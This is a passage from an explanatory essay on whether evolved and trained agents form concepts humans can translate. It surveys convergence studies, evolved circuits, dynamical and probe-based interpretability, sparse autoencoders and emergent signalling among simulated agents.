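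Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents will be common in systems that must predict one part of the world from another with limited capacity, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that fully explains the connection between the observations. This is an intuition they have not proved. The one-bit controller shows why it may not hold for an evolved agent, since choosing the right action can take less information than predicting the world. Selection would be more likely to produce a natural latent if survival depended on prediction. For example, an agent that finds one pond empty would do better if it could infer that the distant pond is empty too and skip the journey.

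Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't identify the internal state that holds it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents trying to communicate would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the recent evidence for convergence comes from neural networks trained on large collections of text or images. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea that an ideal reality lies behind what people perceive.

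To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Each model turns an item into a long list of numbers, and items with similar lists count as neighbours. For each picture, the researchers found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model. They then found the ten nearest captions according to the language model and counted how many of the same items appeared in both sets. The score is the average overlap:

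score = average over all items of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i, and k is the number of neighbours, here ten. A score of 1 means the models share every neighbour. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. They leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or reflects major differences. They also compared 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 standard image-classification tasks agreed more with one another, while the weaker models varied.

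Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why neural networks might converge on the same representations. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A larger network is more likely to be able to form the best representation, if there is one. Finally, neural networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further. These reasons apply poorly to most existing evolved agents, which have small networks and live in worlds that demand only a few skills. Huh and colleagues say that their argument covers only systems that perform well on many tasks. A special-purpose system might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

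They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn to judge how similar two observations, a and b, are by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If a camera and a microphone each recorded events without losing any information, the pictures would occur together in the same pattern as the sounds. Two networks that learned K, one from the pictures and one from the sounds, would then arrive at the same similarities. But the argument strictly requires sensors that lose no information, and the grazing agents of Wang and colleagues sense so little that they miss most of what happens in their world.

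### Re-tests of the hypothesis

Two teams re-examined this evidence in 2026, and both found less convergence than it had suggested. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Some models in the comparison describe each item with up to eight times as many numbers as there are items, which raises scores on some measures even for unrelated models. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

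To correct for this, the team shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then chose the best layers again and recalculated the scores. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling could plausibly produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction changed the results for centered kernel alignment, a common measure that compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are near one another but not about how far apart they are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

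Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether models agree even on which items are neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may match an item with the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one for the same model of car in a different pose. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections.

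A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, so the two kinds of model share something. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed steady as the collection grew when they compared the nearest 1% of items. They think the earlier studies measured only agreement on broad categories, because those studies compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

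A further test used 55 models to see whether newer language models continued the trend. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the newer models agreed less closely with the vision models than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to the original language tests.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that You and colleagues therefore tested large-scale structure another way. For each model, they drew the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counted how many links two models had in common. The overlap rose with model size, but the trend was weaker when they also required the links' lengths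 to match closely. This suggests the models may share some large-scale structure without sharing exact distances. Other researchers have tried to use shared structure to translate one model's internal representations into another's.

Even a perfect similarity score would not prove that two systems have the same concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. When a male jewel beetle mounts a beer bottle, its internal state could represent females, or "female or bottle", or anything brown and shiny. All three interpretations are consistent with a correlation between the state and the objects, and with a correlation between the states of two beetles. The paper recommends studying how a system uses a representation in its tasks.

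*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but objects to the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probability distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on it. This objection matters less for translation, because a reliable alignment would be useful whatever caused it.

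### Why this evidence says little about invented worlds

The language models in these studies learned from human writing, and the vision models learned from photographs. People usually photograph things they have words for. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement they found is to be expected given overlapping internet data. In the original study, the vision models that had learned from images together with text agreed most with the language models.

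The 78 vision models are a partial exception, because some learned from computer-generated images. But Huh and colleagues still compared them on photographs of real places and judged them by tests that people designed. They also acknowledge that AI researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

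An agent that evolves in an invented world learns from neither human writing nor photographs, so results from models trained on them are only weak evidence about it. Experiments with small agents are more relevant, and they give less reason to expect different agents to arrive at the same concepts. For example, Möller and Polani's agents formed different classes even when their bodies were identical, although agents with more memory might form more similar ones.

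Researchers could test whether different minds arrive at the same concepts by evolving several populations separately and presenting agents from each with the same large set of situations. For each situation, they would find which other situations produce the most similar internal states in each agent, then measure how much these sets overlap between agents. A high overlap would show that the agents had converged with one another, but they could do so without having any human concepts.

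### The case for alien concepts

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo argues that reality does not determine which concepts a mind should use. People's categories reflect their needs and the structure of their brains, and an alien visitor might find other features more striking. In the four-object world, for instance, some groupings are more useful to an agent than others, but none is false.

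Accurate knowledge would not necessarily bring minds closer to human concepts either, because systems that understood reality better might agree with one another while moving further from human concepts. Limited computing power could slow this divergence. Del Rivo notes that predicting a cannonball's path takes much less computation with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics, so even a system that knew better physics might keep the familiar concepts for everyday use. But this limit matters less as systems become more powerful, and some advanced concepts make problems easier to solve.

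Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, takes a more extreme view. According to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he essentially rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects an AI's concepts to be fundamentally different from human ones, at least where it matters. Wentworth quotes him as calling AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If that is right, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal terms might be so long that it would be very hard to instil or would not fit at all. People could then not rely on the AI to understand instructions as they meant them, and looking inside it would provide only rough clues. Wentworth gives this view about a 10–20% chance of being basically correct. The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts makes sense.

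A comment under Wentworth's post, which a later commenter attributes to Yudkowsky, makes a milder claim. According to the comment, an AI would probably share some human concepts used only to predict the natural world, such as electrons. The overlap would probably be smaller for concepts about actions and what things make possible, and smallest for concepts that refer to the AI's own workings. For example, an AI for which nothing takes effort might have no concept like "easy to understand".

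On this view, simple evolved agents would be hard to understand, because their categories mostly concern what to do and often depend on their own condition. But they share some conditions with people. A Beach agent needs water too, so "thirst" may describe it better than it would a system that never runs short of anything. Another commenter argues that aliens would presumably have evolved, so their minds would be closer to human minds than a designed AI's would. Shared needs do not guarantee shared social concepts, however. Wang and colleagues' grazing agents cannot recognise relatives on sight, so they have little basis for an idea of family.

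Del Rivo thinks the chance of convergence depends on the kind of concept, and distinguishes three:

- Perceptual concepts cover things such as dogs, tables and people, and qualities such as roundness. These are the ones that Del Rivo expects to stay recognisable, but only in systems that have learned to pick them out, and an agent in a simulated world may have no reason to.
- Theoretical concepts include those of physics and mathematics, where Del Rivo expects the most strangeness. Minsky could still be right that arithmetic is universal, because a system could keep arithmetic and build unfamiliar mathematics on top of it.
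- Specialised concepts exist for a particular purpose. For example, nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn without first having the game of chess. Del Rivo sees no clear pressure for different minds to arrive at the same ones.

Many of an evolved agent's categories, such as a Beach agent's "good place to have behind me", may be closest to specialised concepts, because they help it survive in one particular world. Such concepts are unfamiliar but not necessarily hard to understand. A person who learns the rules of chess soon understands what a pawn is, and the designers of a simulated world already know its rules.

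## Reading an evolved agent's controller from the inside

The designers of a simulated world can record every value in an agent's network at every time step. They can also change any of those values and rerun the same trial, which nobody can do with an animal's brain. The hard part is working out what the values mean, because no engineer assigned them meanings.

### A circuit that does not follow its own diagram

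In an early example, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells. Software sets what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, specified by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and at 0 volts for the other.

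The circuit had no clock, which made it harder to tell the two tones apart. A cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Thompson bred a population of 50 circuits for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. He tested each circuit on the chip with ten half-second bursts of tone and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The last errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

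He then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the connections and found that only about half of the circuit had any path to the output. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant value and tested the circuit again. If the circuit still worked, the program left the cell fixed. In the end, only 32 of the 100 cells contributed to the behaviour.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding one of them at a constant value made the circuit perform much worse, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a circuit diagram.

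The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the 10 °C range of laboratory temperatures during the experiment, but it made errors on one of the tones at 43 °C and on the other at 23.5 °C. When Thompson moved the population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's fitness fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to restore perfect performance.

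A later investigation, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, explained more of the circuit, but not all of it. The researchers temporarily assumed that the cells were behaving as ordinary logic gates and drew the logic diagram. Each input pulse lasted 50 microseconds for one tone and 500 for the other, but the diagram implied that most of the circuit would freeze within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Measurements of power use and internal signals also showed no activity for the rest of the pulse. Yet the circuit had somehow timed the pulse while inactive, since its output was correct for the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending.

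Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The researchers guessed that a charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere in the silicon, but could not confirm it. They did explain the unconnected cells, which slightly change the delays of particularly sensitive signal paths next to them. They also concluded that the circuit is very unlikely to start failing after a long period of normal use, because the input resets it to the same logic state in every cycle. So people can sometimes learn what they need to know about an evolved system without knowing what each part does.

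Everything that affects a simulated agent is in the program, so it has no hidden charge and should be easier to understand in that respect. But its behaviour can still depend on details of the simulation that its designers never thought of as signals.

### State, trajectory and attractor

When a network doesn't divide into parts with separate jobs, researchers can still use dynamical analysis, which describes how the whole network changes over time.

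The starting point is the system's state, meaning all the numbers that determine what it will do next, apart from any input. The state of a network with three neurons is three numbers, so it corresponds to a point in three-dimensional space. In a common type of evolved network, the value y of each neuron changes according to the equation

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + σ(βᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ + input)

τᵢ sets how slowly neuron i responds, βᵢ is a constant bias, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

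As the equation runs, the point traces a path called a trajectory. Many trajectories lead to the same attractor, which is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system settles into from anywhere nearby.

For example, suppose a single neuron has a bias of −4 and a connection to itself with a strength of 8. With no input, its value y stops changing only when y = σ(8y − 4), which has three solutions: about 0.02, exactly 0.5 and about 0.98. The middle one is unstable, because the slightest push sends the neuron away from it. The other two are attractors, so the neuron settles near 0.02 if it starts below 0.5 and near 0.98 if it starts above.

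When the neuron receives a constant input of 2, the low attractor disappears and the neuron starts to rise. With τ = 50, it takes about 110 time steps to pass 0.5. If the input stops before then, the neuron falls back to 0.02; otherwise it continues to 0.98 and stays there after the input ends. One neuron can therefore store whether an input lasted for more than about 110 steps.

The low attractor disappears when the input passes about 1.07. A change like this in the number or type of attractors is called a bifurcation, and much of the work is finding bifurcations. To do this, a researcher holds the input constant, starts the network from many different states and records where it settles each time, then repeats the process for other inputs to map the attractors. The researcher can then replay a real trial and see which attractor the network was heading towards at each moment. The input often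 changes before the network reaches that attractor.

Sometimes an agent never settles into a resting state. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023) evolved pairs of agents to keep up an interaction with each other, and identified 26 circuits that did so reliably. To make a bifurcation analysis possible, they replaced the agents' on-or-off sensor with a continuous one. They found that activity away from equilibrium was essential for the two agents to maintain the interaction, so a list of resting states would miss much of what matters in these circuits.

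An attractor looks like a good candidate for a concept because it is a stable state that many different inputs can lead to. *How active perception and attractor dynamics shape perceptual categorization* presents a model that categorises objects this way. The model explores an object by acting on it and predicting what it will sense. Each successful prediction counts as evidence for a category and pushes the system towards that category's attractor. But the model's builders chose its categories. In an evolved network, the equations might reveal an attractor without showing what it represents. The high state of the single neuron could mean "the light was on for a long time", "a large object passed" or "start walking now".

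### Distinctions that lie outside the network

A further difficulty is that a distinction the agent makes in its behaviour may not be in its network. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve an agent that catches circular objects and avoids diamond-shaped ones. It tells them apart without touching them, by moving relative to them. Its movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves. The difference between circles and diamonds could arise from that loop, so although an observer would naturally say that the agent recognises circles, its network may not contain a circle detector and a diamond detector.

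A much simpler invented agent shows how this is possible. It lives on a row of numbered cells and has no memory and only one sensor, which is on when a bar is overhead. The agent steps right when the sensor is on and left when it is off. A wide bar covers cells 1 to 4, and a narrow bar covers cells 1 and 2. The agent starts in cell 1.

| Step | Cell, wide bar | Sensor, wide bar | Cell, narrow bar | Sensor, narrow bar |
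|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | on | 1 | on |
| 2 | 2 | on | 2 | on |
| 3 | 3 | on | 3 | off |
| 4 | 4 | on | 2 | on |
| 5 | 5 | off | 3 | off |
| 6 | 4 | on | 2 | on |
| 7 | 5 | off | 3 | off |

Suppose wide bars eventually drop food into cells 4 and 5, and narrow bars drop poison there. The agent catches the food and never touches the poison, so it behaves as if it could tell the bars apart. But from step 4 onwards, its sensor readings and choice of movement follow the same pattern under both bars. Someone recording only the controller from then on couldn't tell which bar was overhead. The information is in the agent's position, which the controller doesn't store.

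The agent and the bar together have two attractors, one that alternates between cells 4 and 5 and one that alternates between cells 2 and 3, but the controller alone has neither. If a researcher held the agent still in cell 1 to study its responses, the sensor would stay on under both bars, and the researcher would see no difference between them. Testing an evolved network on a fixed set of inputs, as people often do with networks that classify pictures, can therefore miss differences that appear only when the agent moves.

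Beer's agent is more complicated than this made-up example, which shows only that good discrimination is not enough evidence that the network contains a detector. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to study the network, the body and the surroundings as one system, then see how much of the difference remains when the network is on its own.

### Three neurons that exchange information

*Nectar of the Bots* (Fox and Bullock, 2022) examines the internal workings of agents that communicate. Each agent moves along a line and has a network of three neurons. The agents have no separate signalling channel, so they can influence each other only by moving. One list of 18 numbers sets all the network's weights, biases and time constants, and both agents in a pair use the same list. Fox and Bullock evolved populations of 50 such lists for 5,000 generations.

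In the first task, one agent senses the distance to a target placed between 0.5 and 1.0 on the line, but it can only move between 0 and 0.3. Its partner can go anywhere on the line but cannot sense the target. Each agent senses its own position and whether the other is within 0.4. After 300 time steps, the score depends on how close the partner is to the target. With the best network, the partner finished within 0.05 of the target in 99.2% of trials.

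Both agents using this network first move in the positive direction until they lose contact, which cancels out their random starting positions. They turn back, then turn round once more. The agent that can sense the target times its last turn according to the target's location, which changes when the two regain contact. The partner adjusts its own last turn accordingly and arrives at the target as time runs out. When Fox and Bullock averaged over many starting positions, the time of renewed contact and the target's location had a correlation of −0.996.

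Fox and Bullock conclude that the communication is spread over the whole encounter, because removing the signalling agent at almost any time before the final loss of contact made its partner do worse. The sharp bends in plots of the neurons' values, which look like moments of decision, mark the points where an agent reached the edge of its zone or lost contact with the other.

In their second, harder task, two targets lie on opposite sides of the starting point. Each agent senses only one target, and both agents have to end up at the farther one. Across 20 evolutionary runs, the median best score was close to 0.6, though a few networks reached about 0.9. One of the successful networks seemed easy to describe. The agents appeared to exchange information until about step 120, when one of them either turned towards its own target or kept following its partner.

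This description placed the decision about 70 steps too late. When Fox and Bullock plotted the agents' paths for every combination of target positions, they found that by about step 50, both agents' movements already depended on which target was farther. The agents start in the same place with identical neural states, and their distance sensors have no noise, so a tiny difference in movement is enough to settle which one leads.

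Fox and Bullock argue that a full dynamical account would explain everything the agents do, which leaves little room here for explanations that involve symbols or representations. Their evidence against separate stages of signalling, deciding and acting is strong, but the broader conclusion is less certain. They acknowledge that a complete physical description of a human brain would not mention beliefs either, but people still use beliefs to explain one another's behaviour.

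The result of the first task is also fairly encouraging for translation. An observer who knew how contact time varied with the target's location could read the location from the agents' movements, even though no neuron represents it. But "the target is at 0.8" and "go to 0.8" would be equally good translations of the same signal. In the two-target task, the agents' performance fell steeply and unpredictably when Fox and Bullock placed targets outside the range used during evolution, so an observer could not assume that the code still worked there.

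### Probes and the labels they need

Following every trajectory is feasible with three neurons but not with hundreds. For larger networks, researchers often use a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict some fact about the world from the network's internal state. They record the state h on many occasions, label each recording with the true answer y, and fit a formula such as

predicted y = Wh + b

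Training sets the weights W and the constant b to minimize the errors on one set of recordings. If the probe is also accurate on new recordings, the state contains information about y.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used probes on agents that forage for cows and water in a simulated world of 96 by 96 cells. The agents also avoid predators and sleep, and they see only the 9 by 11 cells around them. Each agent's network has a memory of 512 units. The agents learned by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights so that it collects more reward, which these agents received for keeping health, food, water and energy above half. The methods of analysis would work equally well on a similar evolved network.

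The researchers began by studying behaviour, as a biologist would. In a new arena, the agents first looped outwards from the starting point in a spiral, then started returning directly to places where they had found food. A statistical model of these return trips showed that the agents favoured places they had visited recently and places where they had eaten less often, seen more cows and met fewer predators, while nearby water made no difference to their choices.

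Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained probes on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. Using only the current state, the probes predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than a simple baseline, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. They could not predict position relative to the direction the agent's body was facing. For the same agent, a single probe worked across many arenas.

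This result depended on a second part of the training. Besides choosing actions, the network had to output its position relative to the starting point, and the training penalised its errors. When the researchers removed this requirement, the probes did no better than the baseline. So the agents' most readable concept was one that people had deliberately taught them. It also helped the agents, since those without it did worse in large arenas. A designer could likewise reward evolved agents for reporting their position, but the agents would then no longer be free of human categories.

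To build the probe in this example, someone had to think of "position relative to the starting point" and supply the correct answer for every recording. The statistical model of the agents' choices is similarly limited to the factors that researchers list. If an agent sorted places by "good place to have behind me", a researcher who had not already thought of that category would not discover it with either method.

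A researcher can also misread a successful probe. In the four-object world, the agent's sensors may respond differently to plants and non-plants even though its one-bit controller does not use the difference. A probe attached to the sensors would detect plants perfectly, and the researcher might wrongly credit the agent with a concept of plants. If a probe can predict an agent's future position, the agent may be planning a route, or its network may only register which way it is walking. To tell whether an agent uses the information, a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

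A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, and water is nearby exactly when one is on and the other is off. The two neurons together fully indicate whether water is nearby, but a probe that only adds up their weighted values can't reliably tell, because no weighted sum separates the states that mean water from those that don't.

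### Finding features without labels

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network that learns to compress an agent's internal state into a short list of active features and then rebuild the state from them. If x is the recorded state, z is the list of features and x̂ is the rebuilt state, then

z = max(0, Ax + a)

x̂ = Bz + b

and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

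|x − x̂|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the state. The second penalises having many features active at once, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. There are usually more features than neurons, but only a few should be active at any time.

An autoencoder is useful because a network can represent more categories than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons take the values (1, 0) when an agent sees fruit, (−0.5, 0.87) when it sees water and (−0.5, −0.87) when it sees a thorn bush. Neither neuron corresponds to a single object. The first, for example, has the same value for water and thorn bushes. But the three states point in different directions, so an autoencoder with three features could assign one to each direction.

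The autoencoder would label the features it finds only as 1, 2 and 3. The researcher still has to look at the situations in which each feature is active and write a description. This is easy if feature 1 is active only for fruit, but harder if it is active near fruit, near water when the agent is thirsty, and in some cells that look empty. It may still be possible to interpret an unfamiliar pattern, as researchers have managed to extract new chess concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

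Using an autoencoder also assumes that the agent's categories correspond to directions in the network's state that are active only some of the time. An autoencoder applied to one moment at a time can miss anything that exists only in a sequence of states, such as the timing that Fox and Bullock's agents rely on. Trained this way on the agent under the bars, it could find a feature for "bar overhead" but not one for "wide bar", because no single state of the controller contains that distinction. The controller also has only three neurons, so there would be little reason to use an autoencoder instead of studying the trajectories directly.

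### Describing internal states in words

Another way to name internal states is to train a language model to describe them. The model receives a recording of another network's state and learns to produce a sentence about it. This training requires examples that pair states with correct descriptions.

When the network under study is itself a language model, its input text is a good starting point for those descriptions. An agent in the Beach world receives no text, so the most obvious source is the simulator's log, which could provide sentences such as "there is water two cells ahead and the agent's energy is low". But the log would describe the agent's surroundings in the designers' terms, and the language model would learn to translate every internal state into those terms. It might then describe a state as "water ahead" when "turn left before stepping forward" would predict the agent's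 behaviour better.

As a partial remedy, the sentences could describe what the agent goes on to do in many situations, instead of what is near it. A researcher could also test each description by giving it to someone who has not seen the recording and asking them to predict the agent's next moves. Even so, a language model can write a fluent sentence about a state that has no good description in English, and the fluency would make the mistake harder to notice.

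### Networks that people bred for their pictures

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that evolution doesn't have to produce tangled systems like Thompson's circuit. The evidence comes from networks evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents and received a new set with small mutations. Each image came from a small network that took the coordinates of a point and returned its colour. The networks began very simple and gained neurons and connections over the generations.

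Such networks are unusually easy to inspect. A researcher can feed every point of the picture through the network and draw any neuron's response as a picture too, which shows that neuron's whole behaviour at once.

One Picbreeder network draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network of the same size and shape, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The two skulls look identical, but the networks differ inside. The Picbreeder network is symmetrical from an early stage, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network is a patchwork whose two halves do not match until its last layer.

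Changing one weight at a time makes the difference obvious. In the bred network, one weight makes the mouth taller or shorter and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the face stays in order. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues say their examples are typical, and they published the full set so that others can check. They also found the disorder when they looked at combinations of neurons, which they did in case it came from studying neurons one by one.

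"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" calls the trained network's condition a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that several disconnected mechanisms handle one concept, and "entangled" means that mechanisms that should be separate interfere with one another. If an agent responds to water through three unrelated sets of connections, a translator has no single state to translate. GPT-3, an early language model, may have had the same problem with counting. It correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers every time, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, but it could still be fractured, since the network trained to draw a skull produces the right image despite its fractured representation.

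The skull shows that mutation and selection can produce a network that people find easy to read, but in this case people did the selecting. They like symmetry and notice faces, and a face that changes in sensible ways gives a visitor more interesting choices in the next generation, so it is not surprising that the network's parts match the parts people see. In a world where agents only have to survive, nothing would favour a network for having parts that make sense to a human.

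Human taste may not be the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues put more weight on the lack of a fixed target. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, and had eyes and a mouth before they looked like a skull, so each new feature built on an existing one. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, one of Kumar's co-authors, used the same evolutionary method to reproduce Picbreeder images as set targets, with no people choosing. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which Kumar and colleagues take as a hint of fracture. The experiment both removed the people and added a target, so it can't show which change mattered more.

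Thompson's circuit, which evolved towards a set target, fits the explanation. The Beach agents of Bejjani and colleagues evolved without a set target, which might favour orderly networks. But these agents started with thousands of random connections, whereas the Picbreeder networks started small. Kumar and colleagues think this gradual growth may also have helped make the Picbreeder networks orderly.

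Changing one weight at a time would work on the Beach agents too. If a single change made an agent respond differently to water whether it was drinking, fleeing or reproducing, the agent would probably be using one internal state for water in all three situations. If each change affected only one of the three, or also altered how the agent ate and turned, the network would be handling what we call "water" in separate pieces.

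## The signals that agents invent among themselves

Signals are in one respect easier to study than internal states, because they pass between agents and an observer can record the sender's situation, the signal and what the receiver did next. A signalling system that agents develop on their own is called an emergent language. If such a language had something like words for food or danger, people could begin by learning those.

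### How signalling evolves

A signal helps nobody until another agent responds to it in a useful way, but responding brings no benefit until the signal carries information. Evolution can overcome this problem when an agent's ordinary behaviour already reveals information.

In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, simple agents evolved to tell others in a nest where to find distant food. The designers had provided a signal that could vary in strength, but the agents used its timing instead, varying how soon it began, how long it lasted, or both. An observer who recorded only the signal's strength would have missed this code. Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, traces the timing to the sender's movements, which at first revealed the food's location only incidentally. When the researchers prevented the agents from using timing,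 all 40 populations evolved to use strength.

Most models leave out this early stage. According to *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, they usually fix in advance the channel, the roles of sender and receiver, or the forms that signals can take. Chrupała's model, for example, starts with bee-like agents that can already dance. Bees that dance on a horizontal comb point straight at the food. Bees on a vertical comb can't do this, so they use the angle of their dance from the vertical to represent the angle between the food and the sun.

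In the simulated colonies, pointing evolved when food was moderately hard to find by random search. When food was too sparse, foragers had too few finds to dance about, and when it was abundant, they found it without help. Colonies could later change from pointing to the gravity code without a breakdown in communication. Whether they did depended mainly on the size of mutations and on how much a vertical comb benefited the colony. A translation that worked for one generation could therefore fail for a later one.

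### NoiseWorld

*On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues, 2016) describes how a code evolved in NoiseWorld, a simulated world with no fitness function. NoiseWorld has 100 islands, each starting with 50 robots. Two robots that come close enough to each other produce an offspring, and a randomly chosen robot dies to make room for it.

Each robot can sense its own coordinates but not other robots. It emits one number at a time and receives the number its nearest neighbour emits, but not the neighbour's direction or distance. A set of evolved equations, rather than a neural network, determines both the number each robot emits and the direction it moves.

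In 99 of 100 runs, robots evolved to signal their position. In the run that Grouchy and colleagues describe most fully, a robot from an early stage emitted a signal equal to 4.36 times its latitude. The signal could be translated by dividing it by 4.36, so 2.18 meant a latitude of 0.5.

Later in the same run, a robot's signal depended on its latitude, its longitude and the signal it was receiving. A robot could now emit the same number from many different places, so a list matching signals to places would no longer be enough to interpret them. The relative size of the two robots' signals mattered instead. At first the northern robot emitted the larger number, and the two moved towards each other's latitude. Once they were at the same latitude, the western robot emitted the larger number.

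In the nine runs that reached a stage like this, the busiest island averaged about 23,900 births per 100,000 time steps, compared with 20,000 in the 90 runs with the simpler code and 7,600 in runs without communication. Some populations used the opposite convention for north and south, and others relied mainly on east and west.

Grouchy and colleagues call the later code symbolic because a signal has meaning only in relation to another signal. That label is generous because, as they also point out, the equations amount to a simple control system that brings two robots to the same point. As with Fox and Bullock's agents, an observer could translate the larger number in the early phase as a description ("I am north of you") or as a command ("go north").

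### One round of a referential game

A NoiseWorld robot inherits its code and cannot change it. Most of the recent evidence about emergent languages comes from agents that learn their signals within a lifetime, usually neural networks whose weights change during training, which limits how far it applies to evolved agents. An inherited code changes only over generations, and relatives share most of it, whereas a learned code depends on an agent's past partners.

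Researchers usually study learned signals with a referential game, which descends from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker sees a target and sends a signal, which a listener must use to pick out the target. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) use a version in which any agent can play either role.

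A round begins when the program draws two agents at random from the population and makes one the speaker. Both agents see the same few objects, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker's network calculates how well each word in its vocabulary fits each object, then scores the words:

score(word) = fit(word, target) − highest fit(word, any other object)

Suppose the target is a red patch and the other patches are orange and blue. One word fits red at 5, orange at 4.5 and blue at 0, so it scores 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Another fits red at only 3, but it fits orange at 0 and blue at 1, so it scores 3 − 1 = 2. The speaker will probably send the second word, even though the first fits red better. (Toquebiau and colleagues use a smooth approximation of this formula, and the speaker picks words at random with probabilities that depend on their scores.)

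The listener sees the patches in a different order. It uses its own network to calculate how well the word fits each patch, and picks the best match. The words mean nothing at first, so early successes are luck. If the listener picks the target, the speaker becomes more likely to send that word in similar scenes. If it picks wrongly, the program shows it the target and the speaker's network stays the same. In both cases the listener's network links the word more closely to the target, and the listener becomes more likely to use the word when it speaks.

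### How Steels's agents form categories and name them

In *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems* (1998), Luc Steels studied how agents form categories and how words spread among them as two linked procedures, which he called the discrimination game and the naming game.

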